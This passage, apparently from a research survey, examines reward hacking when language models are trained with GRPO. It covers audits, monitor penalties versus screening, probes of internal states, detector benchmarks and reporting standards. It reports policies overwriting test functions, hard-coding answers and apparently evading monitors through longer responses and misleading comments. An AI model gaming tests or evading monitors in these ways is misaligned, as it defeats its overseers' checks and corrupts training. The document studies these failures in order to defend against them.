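| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the audits. The unprojected version, which moves directly against $h$ and so in effect penalises confirmed errors, finished slightly ahead of the projected version at every audit rate. Projection only made the improvement faster, with 85.0% correct after five updates compared with 65.6% without it. Both versions also keep working when every response in a group passes, a case in which GRPO has no effect.

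The main obstacle is the number of audits. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took 72 audits per run, and each run sampled only 320 responses. At the same ratio of audits to sampled responses, the 5.3 million responses used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero would require about 1.2 million audits. Auditing a much smaller share may be enough, but this experiment didn't test that. It also had perfect labels and a single shortcut that appeared in every prompt.

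### Penalties and screening

An automatic monitor can check every response for gaming. If it flags one, the developer can either subtract a penalty from the reward or exclude the response from the update.

Researchers compared penalties and screening by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the policy overwrite the function that ran its tests. Without a defence, the policy discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the final policies gamed 79% of problems. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced this to about zero and screening to 0.9%. Neither defence reduced performance, and the defended policies solved slightly more problems than one trained without the loophole.

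Imperfect monitors separated the two methods. Gaming exceeded 20% in four of the screened runs but in only one of an equal number of penalised runs. Penalties did more damage to the policy's coding, though, with scores about 2.3 points lower than screening at the same monitor accuracy. Both cost a lot of performance when the monitor was a cheap language-model judge, which was right only about half the time during training. (Telling the policy that gaming was allowed, as in inoculation prompting, gave weaker and less predictable protection.)

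Screening is weaker because it removes gamed responses without penalizing them. The monitors checked for successful gaming, so responses that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem were still rewarded, and the model overwrote tests more and more often. Heavy screening also leaves few responses in each update, so any gamed response the monitors miss has more influence.

A penalty can fail because it is slightly too small. In the run where it failed, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, a response that passed earned 3.5, and the penalty was 3. The monitor missed one gamed response in ten, so gaming earned

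$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

on average. That is more than an honest failure earned, and most honest attempts failed. A penalty above 3.33 would have removed the advantage, but it would also have made every false alarm more costly.

Accuracy alone didn't predict which monitor worked. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states, was only about 80% accurate during training. Using it as a penalty kept gaming at zero, while gaming averaged 15% with an otherwise perfect monitor that had 10% of its verdicts flipped. One possible reason is that accuracy counts missed gaming and false alarms together. A probe that catches nearly all gaming would protect well even if false alarms on honest responses lowered its accuracy.

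### Why a policy can game a penalty

With a penalty, the policy no longer trains on the verifier's score $r$ but on

$$r' = r - \lambda m$$

where $m$ is 1 if the monitor flags the response and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. This is a new verifier with its own false positives, namely the shortcuts that pass the original check without being flagged.

GRPO gives the shortcuts that a monitor misses an even larger advantage. If six honest attempts in a group of eight fail and two gamed ones pass, each gamed response gets an advantage of +1.73 without a monitor. If the monitor flags one of them and $\lambda$ is 1, the flagged response's reward drops to zero and the missed one's advantage rises to +2.65. The penalty therefore removes the shortcuts the monitor recognises but speeds up the spread of any it doesn't. Retrained judges also miss some shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi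 report that a fresh search still found strings that fooled them 8.75% to 31% of the time.

The LeetCode runs contained hints of such evasion. The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points in runs where the policy ended up gaming despite the monitor, but barely changed in the others. In one run, responses grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long responses. In another run, with the probe, comments that misdescribed the code became more common. There were too few runs to show that evading the monitor caused either change.

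*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that a monitor can keep working when it is used as a penalty in training. The monitor scores each token using Qwen3-8B's internal states as the model writes code, then averages the eight highest scores. Its training data included both successful and failed attempts at shortcuts, which avoids the gap that let shortcut-taking grow under screening. A version that also uses features of the finished files scores a response with a shortcut higher than an honest response to the same problem 99.7% of the time, and takes 8 milliseconds.

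When the researchers used the monitor as a strong penalty in GRPO, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The monitor stayed accurate as the policy changed, and the policy kept producing honest, correct solutions. But the prompts had invited cheating, because Qwen3-8B otherwise took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts. The experiment is therefore a strong test of whether the penalty suppresses familiar shortcuts, but a weaker test of whether the policy would discover unfamiliar ones.

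A monitor of internal states may be harder to evade than one that reads text. The policy must take the shortcut while its internal states resemble those of honest work, so rewording a comment isn't enough. But Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models evaded such monitors too.

Wu and Tang's remedy for policies that replace their tests also uses internal states. It reduces the advantage of responses that score high on a "shortcut" direction. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut Phi-4-mini's gaming from nearly all of its responses to 24.9%. It also raised the share of problems the model solved to 12.0%, most of the way to the share solved by the copy that never had access to its tests. Suppressing the same direction only after training, during text generation, left gaming at 72.3%.

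### How well do detectors work on stored responses?

A detector can also warn the developer without changing the reward, so training doesn't reward the policy for evading it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors on 154 hard programming problems, using stored solutions from commercial coding agents. The agents could see the tests and edit the test files.

- Held-out tests flag a solution that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Of 14 such solutions, seven were gaming, three used a rule of thumb that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other rule-of-thumb solutions passed the hidden tests as well.
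- File-edit checks mostly caught Gemini deleting the test file after it had solved the problem, apparently to tidy up.
- GPT-5, acting as a judge, raised one false alarm and missed no known case on problems with a clear specification.

The data contained only 12 gamed solutions, so the judge's seemingly excellent result is uncertain. People reviewed mainly the solutions a detector had flagged, so gaming that fooled every detector would count as honest. Some agents hard-coded answers but still failed the visible tests, and a monitor that checks only passing solutions would miss them.

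Judges did much worse on the benchmark in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). It has 517 records of coding sessions, of which 249 are honest and the rest cover 54 kinds of gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records under instructions to make the gaming subtle, and engineers checked them. GPT-5.2 scored a macro-F1 of 0.45 when it judged one record at a time. Macro-F1 averages performance on gamed and honest records, and random guessing would score about 0.50 on a set this evenly divided.

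Showing the detector several records together raised its best score to 0.63, because it could compare a suspicious session with ordinary ones. Gaming that is recognisable only from the code's purpose remained much harder to detect than gaming visible in the code's form. Deshpande and colleagues tested the comparison only on stored records, but it would be easy to add to GRPO training, which already samples several responses per question. Detection improved when more of the records were without gaming, so the method should work best early in training, before most responses in a group involve gaming.

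EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed that measures gaming during training without a judge. It has about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier, plus one secure verifier. The difference between the flawed and secure scores should show how much the policy games the flawed verifiers. But part of the difference came from ordinary bugs that a weak test suite had missed, so someone still has to read a sample of the responses.

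The amount of gaming in the testbed also depended on the model being trained. Qwen3 models learned to game very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B did so in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in under 5%. A defence tested only on Qwen3 might therefore look effective because there was little gaming to prevent. EleutherAI also proposes canaries, which are easily gamed problems placed in an evaluation to give early warning, but hasn't yet reported a test of them.

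### What should a study report?

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting standard that would make such results comparable. Its central requirement is to measure both of the verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 responses each time and has a trusted checker label 100 of the accepted ones and 100 of the rejected ones. Scaling up those labels might give:

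| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (training reward) | 400 | 900 |
| Accepted but wrong | 40 | 270 |
| Rejected but correct | 30 | 5 |
| Correct in total (true reward) | 390 | 635 |
| False-positive rate | 40/610 = 7% | 270/365 = 74% |
| False-negative rate | 30/390 = 8% | 5/635 = 1% |

The policy in this example improved by about half as much as its training reward suggests. Although the verifier's code may not have changed, its false-positive rate rose tenfold because most of the remaining wrong responses were ones it accepts. Measuring the error rate only once, before training, would not have shown this increase.

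The standard also includes plotting a trusted reward beside the training reward throughout the run, to show when the two diverge. The trusted reward must not be used in the update, or the policy will start to optimise it too. It also needs checking, since a policy that learned to fool a small judge also fooled the stronger judge used as the trusted reward.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one, because a run that collapses late can still have a good best score. They ask for several random seeds and more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Seeds matter just as much when judging a defence, because half of Li and colleagues' ten identical MATH runs never collapsed even though they had no defence. A single clean run with a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence worked.
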